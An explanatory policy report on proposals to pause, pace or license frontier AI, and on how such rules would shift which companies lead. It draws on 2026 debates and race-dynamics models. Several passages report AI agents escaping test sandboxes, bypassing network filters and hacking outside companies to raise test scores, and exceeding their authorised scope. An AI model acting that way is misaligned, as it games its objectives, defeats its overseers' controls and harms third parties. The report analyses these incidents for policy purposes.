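# How AI pauses and strict regulation affect who develops frontier AI

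## What has been proposed, and whom would it bind?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. A handful of companies build them. Since 2023 researchers, campaigners and legislators, and more recently the heads of some of those companies, have proposed halting or slowing that work because they think it could lead to human extinction or to systems that people cannot control. Any such rule would apply to some developers and not others, so it would affect which companies and countries build the most capable systems and who may use them, as well as the speed of development.

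People use the terms for these proposals loosely. After taking part in a 2023 debate on pausing AI, David Manheim thought that many opponents had attacked something different from what supporters wanted, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. In this report, a *pause*, or moratorium, is a halt to training or research that would raise the most advanced capabilities, either for a set time or until some condition holds. *Pacing* means deliberately slowing that work, without necessarily stopping training, so that safety research and oversight can keep up. A *capability ceiling* forbids systems above a set level but lets developers below it catch up. *Licensing* requires official permission before a developer trains or releases a system. Most of these rules need a way to identify the systems they cover, usually a *compute threshold*, which is an amount of training computation above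 which the rule applies, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic). A developer can calculate how much computation a training run will use before it begins, when nobody yet knows what the finished system will be able to do.

### The case for slowing down

The fear is that AI systems will pursue goals their developers did not choose and that nobody will be able to stop them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave one reason for taking this seriously now as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building the next generation of AI. He argued that this loop had sped up progress drastically since about the summer and could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

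His second reason was an accident that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed on 21 July 2026. Its agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. They did it to score higher on a cybersecurity test, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The damage was small. Amodei thinks a more capable swarm of agents, just as badly aligned with its makers' intentions, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure within six to twelve months, though he offered this as a worry rather than a calculation. Some AI industry employees are more pessimistic. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of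 the present path, in a statement that Cappelletti (2026) quoted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

Slowing down helps only if somebody uses the time. Amodei says he saw little sense in a pause in 2023 because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Participants in the 2023 debate had a similar idea, the "surgical pause", in which the leader waits until dangerous systems are close, then stops for a little less time than the nearest rival needs to catch up. If China were two years behind, the West could stop for just under two years. But Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody may know when the danger is close or how long the lead is. The idea still ties safety to competition, because the leader's margin sets the length of the pause.

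### Who has asked for what

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter whose signatories asked AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to a later press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Elon Musk was the only head of an AI company to sign, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*. The organisers of a debate that autumn could find nobody to defend a plain six-month pause, and Astral Codex Ten describes the letter as a compromise that its own signatories did not much like.

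The institute's October 2025 statement instead called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities across the board, until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. The prohibition would have no fixed end date. Developers could continue working on less capable systems, and the leading developer would reach the limit first.

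A third appeal, "Pacing the Frontier", came from inside the companies in July 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, with 1,224 employees of frontier companies as signatories. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. One count at the time included 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google; Musk's xAI was notably absent. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development.

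They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also stresses. OpenAI's endorsement likewise put the need for pacing "at some point in the future". A request to stop now would immediately change the order of competitors. Tools for a later slowdown bind no one until they are used, so preparing them leaves that order roughly unchanged, unless developers hurry to finish large training runs before the tools exist.

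Amodei's September essay crosses from preparing to slowing, though he says plainly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the testing organisation METR, continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this alone and asked governments to require it of the others.
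2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Parts of this would need government support, because competition law may stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that frontier AI development needs pacing. Amodei also attached conditions about China. According to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, so he wants limits on exports of advanced chips and better protection against the theft of models. His sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asked for legislation instead.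 Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists what he wants in that legislation, including government authority to block models that fail independent safety tests, which comes close to licensing.

Anthropic has slowed some of its work. It delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and it now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control") adds that Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier that same month, so "pacing" can still allow frequent releases.

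Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the toughest bill before the US Congress on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and immediately pause work on systems whose training took 10^25 operations or more. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules in place, after which any company building or selling such systems would need a charter from the department, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. During the pause, developers could train, modify or fine-tune these systems only to remove dangerous capabilities or disable them. They also could not deploy advanced models that had not yet been released, according to Teknofilo, in *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*. The deployment ban does not seem to cover models already on the market,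 which would favour whoever had released the best one before the bill passed.

The capability threshold in this bill is not quite settled. In an early summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, while in Stan's account of the bill as introduced, it covers systems that exceed human performance in most of them. The first wording would stop developers sooner. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January 2027, TechRadar reports in *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Sanders had earlier drafted a moratorium on new data centres, which would limit the supply of computing but not restrict training itself.

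Disclosure and audit laws require much less. California's SB 53, for example, makes large developers publish a safety framework. Anthropic proposed a federal version in June 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* lists its main requirements: a published safety framework, a risk report at least every six months, notice of serious security incidents within 15 days, and an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer.

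| Proposal | Whom it binds | What it restricts | Whom it leaves free |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's own pause or slowdown | The company that makes the promise | Its next training run, or its use of new models to build their successors | Every rival |
| Pacing agreement among companies | The companies that join | How fast members raise capabilities, and on what safety conditions | Companies that stay out; developers in countries without an agreement |
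| National moratorium | Developers within the country's legal reach, above a compute threshold | Training, modifying and releasing advanced systems | Developers abroad; smaller systems |
| Licensing | Anyone who wants to build or sell advanced systems in the country | Work without a permit | Permit holders, within their terms; smaller systems |
| Disclosure and audit law | Developers above a threshold of size or computation | Secrecy and untested release, more than development itself | Smaller developers; those beyond the law's reach |
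| International treaty | States that join and, through their laws, the developers on their territory | Whatever the text names: superintelligence alone, or all training above a threshold | States that refuse; projects that inspectors cannot find |

One proposal can fit in several rows. The Sanders–Casar bill starts with a moratorium and then moves to licensing, and its sponsors also want the United States to seek agreements against superintelligence worldwide, according to a September announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

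### Who is at the frontier, and how far ahead

In late 2026 the companies at or near the frontier are American: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with Meta and xAI (now part of Musk's SpaceX) also competing. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are behind them. Observers disagree about how close the leading companies are to one another. In September, Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated and that the others would struggle to catch them. Google then released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November and claimed that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. This is the company's own claim about one kind of work, but it makes a settled two-company lead look doubtful.

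A *lead* here means the time a follower would need, at a stated speed, to reach the leader's present capability. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Amodei runs one of the companies and has reasons to describe the race as close. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead over China is larger, at least when judged by whether China could go on to advance the frontier itself (a later section covers the measured gaps). On Amodei's figures, a six-week delay could erase half of a company's lead over a rival three months behind.

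The cost of computing keeps the group small before any rule applies. The Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can sustain about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training. At that rate, a run of 10^25 operations, the figure in the bill, would need roughly 7 million chip-hours, or some 3,200 chips working for three months. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, it would cost about $17 million, which many companies could afford. Very few organisations could obtain the chips and money for a run a hundred times larger, which would need 320,000 chips for the same three months and cost about $1.7 billion, excluding staff and failed experiments.

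Developing a frontier model is hard, but matching its capabilities later gets steadily easier because better training methods reduce the computation required. In its June proposal, Anthropic expected the computation needed for a dangerous model to fall over time. A company with no hope of leading may therefore still be able, in a few years, to build a model that today's leaders would call dangerous.

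A licensing law's effect on who develops frontier AI is the difference between the outcome with the law and the outcome without it at the same date. Suppose that such a law passes and that in 2029 three companies build frontier systems. That number alone is not evidence that the law shut anyone out, since computing costs might have left only three companies anyway. The gap between leading companies and their competitors could also change without the law. Quintin Pope argued in the 2023 debate that AI centralises power by default, and if AI systems increasingly build their successors, the leaders could pull away even without regulation. Competitors could equally close the gap by cheaply imitating the leaders' systems.

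### Three claims about who gains

The first claim is that costly rules entrench the companies already in front. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, complained after Amodei's November essay that the frontier laboratories, with their large legal staffs, would end up drafting the rules and shutting newcomers out. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. Anthropic's lead is a reason to scrutinize the proposal, but it cannot establish what the proposal would do, since a company may sincerely want a rule that also suits it. The related charge of *regulatory capture* is that firms shape rules or regulators to serve themselves and not the public.

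The racing claim is that a pause lets whoever does not pause take the lead. As Astral Codex Ten puts it, if America stops and China does not, America gives up its lead and gains little. The same holds among companies, because those that care most about safety are the most likely to obey. A rule can hardly entrench a leader against a rival and also help that same rival catch up. But a national law could protect Anthropic from American start-ups while causing it to lose ground to a laboratory in China.

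Displacement is the claim that restricted work moves to developers or places that the rule does not reach. Nora Belrose, a critic of pauses in the 2023 debate, predicted that illegal laboratories would train their models remotely on hardware in countries without a pause, and that the least safety-conscious researchers would leave for employers there. The worry is that people, money or computing will move to someone less accountable, whereas the race argument is about rivals that are already developing AI.

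A *less accountable* actor, for this purpose, is a developer that faces less outside testing, disclosure, legal liability or public scrutiny than the one it replaces. An observer can check each of these:

- Do people from outside test its models, and may they examine training as well as the finished product?
- Does it publish its safety rules and risk reports, and must it report serious incidents by a deadline?
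- Can people whom its systems harm sue it, and can a regulator fine it or block a release?
- Can employees, journalists and legislators find out what it is doing and speak about it without punishment?

Formal duties can overstate what outsiders can actually see and do, which is what matters. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 but uses another in practice, and that evaluators inside the laboratories have not received the full employee-like access that the companies promised. Outsiders may also be able to inspect a model without being able to control it. If a developer publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download, outsiders can test the model freely, but no regulator can recall it.

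Accountability also does not guarantee safety. OpenAI had outside testers, published reports and many journalists watching it, and its agents still broke into Hugging Face. The public knows about the break-in because the companies involved disclosed it, whereas a secret project could have the same kind of accident without disclosing it.

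## If one careful company stops, who takes its place?

If Anthropic stopped training new models tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would probably carry on. Critics of stopping alone think the world would then be worse off, because the most dangerous systems would come from companies that take less care. In 2023 a commenter in the forum discussion *ai pause will likely backfire* wrote that a halt by a single company or country "differentially advantages the least responsible actors". This is the replacement argument, and it rests on four premises:

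- The company that stops is more careful than its rivals.
- The rivals do not slow down in response.
- Its customers, staff and computing pass to them.
- It loses influence over how other companies build AI and over what governments require.

Each week that a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over customers, investors and the best researchers, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast episode from a charity that gives career advice. Decker (2026), in *Three Points on AI Safety*, adds a less obvious cost. Monitoring and delays are expensive, and he thinks companies can afford them only with a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused and the trailing companies drew level, he expects that companies would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI start-up, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.)

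Rough numbers help show where people disagree. RogerDearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), guessed that Anthropic might see perhaps an 80% chance of things going well if it builds the decisive systems, and 60% if somebody else does. If we also assume a 90% chance if everyone slows down, and an even chance that Anthropic gets there first if it carries on, then carrying on gives a 70% chance of a good outcome. Stopping gives 60% if the rivals ignore it and 90% if they follow, so stopping is better if the chance that they follow is above one in three. If Anthropic's greater care added only 5 points instead of 20, making its figure 65%, a chance above one in twelve would be enough. Nobody can measure these quantities, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that carrying on may itself make everyone hurry.

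A company that stops alone also directly delays the frontier only by its lead over the next company, and in November 2026 that lead was tiny. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and trailed it by three points on another index. Nearly all the benefit of stopping would therefore have to come from how rivals and legislators respond, or from the safety research the company's staff do in the meantime.

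### From a promise to pause to a condition about rivals

Holden Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that if it were up to him, the world would pause at once. He was much less sure about a partial pause. If badly designed rules amounted to an honour system, people who worried about the risks might drop out of AI development while less worried people raced ahead, and protective measures would fall further behind capabilities. He still thought, with very low confidence, that even a weakly enforced American moratorium could be good if it had broad public support. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

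As a compromise, he favoured responsible scaling policies, in which a company says in advance which dangerous capabilities would make it pause if it lacked the right safeguards. People who disagreed about how dangerous AI is today might still agree on those conditions.

Anthropic had pledged to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0 of its policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic made the change to avoid slowing development and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, described the new version as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow or stop, in a list of complaints included in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

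The new condition turns the replacement argument into company policy. It also makes a pause least likely in a close race, when companies have the most reason to cut corners. With gaps as short as Amodei describes, a company may rarely have a "significant" lead.

OpenAI had already made a similar move. According to 80,000 Hours, it changed its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. Under rules like these, a careless company near the frontier does damage beyond its own models, because it gives other companies grounds to loosen their safeguards.

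In his November essay, quoted in Lifland's (2026) *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Amodei rejects a pause partly because he believes that safe development is possible. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Outsiders have no obvious way to tell how close the company is to changing its mind.

### The dispute over stopping alone

In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, published a post called "Against SURA". The letters stand for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". His target, in the definition that Mowshowitz quotes in a reply, is the view that companies which take alignment seriously must stop whatever their rivals do, that their worried employees must quit even if they work on safety, and that worried countries must restrict AI even if other countries race on. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue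 the goals its makers intend.)

Alexander wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but does not expect one. He thinks much of the hope lies in Plan C, his name for everything else. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes a plan in which the careful companies build as long a lead as they can, pause among themselves to make one system safe, and release it just before the others catch up. This is much like the "surgical pause" of the 2023 debate. A company that stops now gives up the lead it would need for that final pause.

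The value of such a lead depends on whether it is long enough to make AI safe. Alexander put the overall chance of catastrophe at 25% and thought a really good version of Plan C had a better than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect anyone to solve alignment alone with a lead of six to twelve months. If Habryka is right, the careful company loses little by giving up its lead, because it could not have made AI safe in that time.

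In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) thinks Alexander chose too easy a target. Irving defends a limited pause in which one frontier company stops its big training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too, on terms that suit its own teams. The researchers move to alignment and product work, so nobody has to quit and the company can keep improving what it sells. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training. It therefore loses only some months of progress in return for a chance to change what its rivals do.

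Irving does not think it would be easier to get a company to promise that it will pause if the others do. To keep that promise, the company would later have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour, which companies tend not to do, whereas any company can stop its own training runs. But his own plan has the same problem later, because somebody has to decide whether the others have slowed enough to justify staying stopped.

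Mowshowitz accepts that SURA would hurt Plan C if everyone followed it. But the careful companies are not about to lose all their staff, and he thinks a few more resignations or calls to stop could help or harm. He also objects on moral grounds that "someone else would do it" does not excuse helping to build something that might kill everyone. He allows that a cost-benefit case could still outweigh this objection, as long as people admit that the wrong remains.

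Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, asks what would happen if everybody reasoned as Alexander does. Each company can see itself as the careful one that has to win, and he argues that Plan C then amounts to open racing in practice. In a reply quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander answered that his first choice is a mutual pause and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. This shows that he wants a bargain, but Buterin's practical difficulty remains, because until the bargain is struck, a company following Plan C and a company that simply wants to win will both train the strongest models they can.

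### What happened when companies slowed down in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some of their work in 2026 without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June, and Amodei later wrote that this probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. A company that delays selling a finished model, as Anthropic did, can presumably still use it for its own research, so rivals gain more commercially than they do in research.

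OpenAI paused training for the first time after the attack on Hugging Face in July. For two weeks, it stopped the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment, as Axios reported on 18 August in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

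Anthropic slowed some of its own work at about the same time. On 31 August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks, for several weeks. It may have been following OpenAI's example, but it was also dealing with recent accidents of its own. It still released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

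OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the company's network filters and questioned an outside chatbot. By 25 September, OpenAI had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

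There is little sign that this made anyone else slow down. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #189*, and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Google also released several models. Anthropic later delayed its next main training run, but said its main reasons were the protection of its model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy) and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

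OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol by 19 November and was roughly level with Anthropic again. So a company can stop some of its training for a few weeks and remain competitive. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have been ahead without the pauses.

We can learn even less from revenue and share prices. On 29 September Axios reported, from unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, against more than $40 billion in reports from mid-August. Even if that is right, the report came only days after the second pause began. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of 30 November, when outlets including Axios ran stories such as Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day. Investors had also known about the delay since October,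 because Anthropic disclosed it among the risks in the filing for its stock market listing and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

These episodes are a weak test of the replacement argument, mainly because they were so short. OpenAI's first pause lasted two weeks, its existing products stayed on sale, and a slightly delayed model gave customers no reason to switch. The OpenAI pauses also came after accidents. The company had to repair its controls anyway, so what it lost by pausing is hard to separate from what it lost through the accidents, and rivals could treat the matter as OpenAI's problem. Neither company offered to stay paused if the others joined in, as Irving wants somebody to do.

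Outsiders also could not check how much really stopped. The blog Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins, though it accepts that something moved, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of initial training and would use the time and computing power for later stages, as it might have done anyway. Rivals would have the same doubts, and they are unlikely to slow down for a pause they suspect is not real.

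### Where staff, computing and influence would go

The publicly known departures in 2026 were from companies that kept developing AI, whereas the replacement argument predicts that researchers will leave a company that stops. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* reports that Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google, where his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper, because he thought AI was already progressing too fast. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a public warning about the danger. A few resignations are weak evidence of what thousands of employees would do if their employer stopped for a year, and some ambitious researchers surely would leave. But they do suggest that a company that carries on loses the people most worried about the risks. Karnofsky feared that a badly designed pause would cause the same loss.

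Computing capacity would move to other developers more slowly than people would. Calvin lists $500 billion in computing deals for Anthropic, and commitments of that size would not disappear during a three-month pause. The company could use the chips to serve customers and do safety research. If the pause lasted years, it would probably have to give up or resell much of that capacity, and the most eager buyers would be other AI developers.

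Amodei says that Anthropic changes its rivals' behaviour partly through hiring. According to a passage reprinted on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, he asks recruits who chose the company for some responsible practice to say so to the employers they turned down, and those employers then take more interest in the practice. This requires a company that good researchers want to join, but that company does not obviously need the best model in the world. By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place, yet Calvin's list also includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". If Amodei's concession is right, Anthropic would keep most of its influence after a pause that set it back a few months, but not after one long enough to make it irrelevant to customers and recruits.

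### Is the company that stops the more careful one?

Anthropic is the usual example of the careful company, and some evidence supports this. Amodei answered Calvin by pointing to the delay of Mythos, heavy filtering against biological misuse, support for California's SB 53 and for export controls, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices required substantial sacrifices, though he thinks circumstances forced several of them. Calvin's complaints include the weakened pause commitment and the heavy use of computing to speed up AI research. A company can be more careful than its rivals about releasing a model while being just as eager to build the next one.

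Anthropic's safety record is also flawed. In July it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, and that a malicious software package from one of them had run on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company then told Congress in a letter that the misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals in the models, best explained the incidents, but later walked the letter back.

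OpenAI's agents did more damage. 80,000 Hours also reports that OpenAI's testers said they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released the model anyway. Even so, counting incidents is a poor way to rank companies, because a company that looks hard for accidents and publishes them will seem worse than one that does neither.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of December 2025 gave no developer better than a C+. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored in the C range, and xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers scored well below them. The grades predate the accidents of 2026, and the institute campaigns against superintelligence. If the grades are even roughly right, the replacement argument is weaker than it first appears when only one company stops. If Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI or Google would take its place, and the difference in care would be modest.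 The difference would be much larger if all three stopped and left the frontier to xAI or Meta.

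## When would competing companies slow down together?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask why companies struggle to do what their leaders say they want.

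Researchers have built several mathematical models of the race between AI companies. The models can't forecast what OpenAI will do next year, because their inputs are guesses. But researchers can use them to identify which assumptions an argument about pausing needs, and to draw fairly definite conclusions about who ends up in front.

### Teams that cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c between 0 and some maximum µ, then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, the "enmity", measures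 how much it minds losing. When µ is small, the teams differ little in capability, so choosing less safety can decide who wins.

The model predicts a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Suppose n teams compete and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds the same amount of risk in the one in n cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

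Knowledge makes things worse. With µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas in the paper give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival just behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Adding more teams usually increases the danger too. But if each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than caution, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut their precautions and a weak team is then unlikely to win.

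As long as each team knows at least its own capability, the most capable team always wins. Cutting corners on safety makes the race more dangerous but doesn't change the teams' order. A rule that held every team to the same level of safety would therefore not change who wins, but a rule that bound only the most capable team could let the second-best team win.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) present a related model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) has a negative expected value for them. They also find that splitting the industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed, so mergers can make people safer in some circumstances. Reducing the risk of catastrophe can therefore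 conflict with limiting the concentration of power.

### When two companies both prefer to slow down

The 2013 model leaves no room for a pause, since each team chooses its safety level once and can't react to what the others do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing flat out). Four quantities matter most:

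- Safety, meaning the state of alignment research or of institutions' readiness, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.
- A firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α.
- Its rival's capability lowers that profit at a smaller rate β.
- Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, disaster can strike at a rate λ, called the hazard. It ends both firms' profits for good.

Start with the two firms tied, level with safety, and suppose the hazard is constant whenever they are ahead of it. If both race, each firm's profit grows at α − β, because its own progress helps it and the rival's hurts it. The firms discount future profits at rate r, and the chance of disaster works like an extra discount. Per unit of today's profit, racing forever is worth

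R = 1 / (r + λ − (α − β)).

If both instead move at exactly the speed of safety, their profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but they run no risk. Pacing forever is worth

P = 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

P is larger than R when λ > (1 − g)(α − β), meaning that the yearly hazard from racing is greater than the extra profit growth it brings. The discount rate cancels out.

If α − β is 0.2 a year and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the firms do better by pacing when the hazard is above 0.1 a year, which is roughly a 9.5% chance of disaster in the first year. With a discount rate of 0.25, pacing is worth 6.7 times current annual profit. Racing is worth 10 times if the hazard is 0.05, and only 4 times if it is 0.2. (The model needs a discount rate above α − β, or endless safe racing would be worth an infinite amount. That is a rather impatient company.)

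This comparison shows only which outcome both firms would prefer. Whether they get it depends on how each would respond to the other, so the paper has two cutoffs and three regions. When the hazard rises with the distance ahead of safety, the paper uses an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the safety line equally valuable. If α is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the difference is still 0.2.

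- Below (1 − g)(α − β), here 0.1 a year, the firms race. Permanent joint pacing from a tie on the safety line cannot be an equilibrium.
- Between that figure and (1 − g)α, here 0.3 a year, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, the pacing strategy is still an equilibrium, but racing whatever happens is not.

The lower cutoff is the same number as in the payoff comparison because a firm can always secure at least the racing payoff by racing, whatever its rival does, so no firm will accept pacing that is worth less. The upper cutoff comes from a different calculation, for a leader whose rival never slows down. If this leader drops to the speed of safety for a while, it gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the hazard, but it doesn't save the β that it would save if its rival slowed down too.

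In the middle region, which runs from a hazard of 0.1 to 0.3 a year with these figures, the firms can get stuck in a race that both dislike. At a hazard of 0.2, racing leaves each firm 40% worse off than pacing would, yet neither can fix this alone. If one of two tied firms slows down while the other races, the danger doesn't fall, because the rival still pushes the frontier forward. The width of the region is (1 − g)β, and it increases the more companies' progress hurts their rivals.

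In this model, faster safety research and more patient firms favour pacing. But when the hazard rises in proportion to how far firms are ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

### The leader's lead

In the paper's pacing strategy, two competing firms slow down together only once they are tied, rather than slowing at once and keeping their places. Until then, the firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader advances only as fast as safety does, or stops completely if it is already beyond what is safe. If safety advances at half the racing speed, a three-month lead disappears in six months, or in three if the leader stops.

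The rival catches up with the leader but does not overtake it, whereas critics of pausing usually fear that it would. This result depends on the rival stopping at that point. In one of the paper's examples, the leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival then keeps racing. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced. The loss is small, but it is enough to make a profit-maximising leader refuse to slow down. A leader far beyond what is safe may also refuse, since it would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up.

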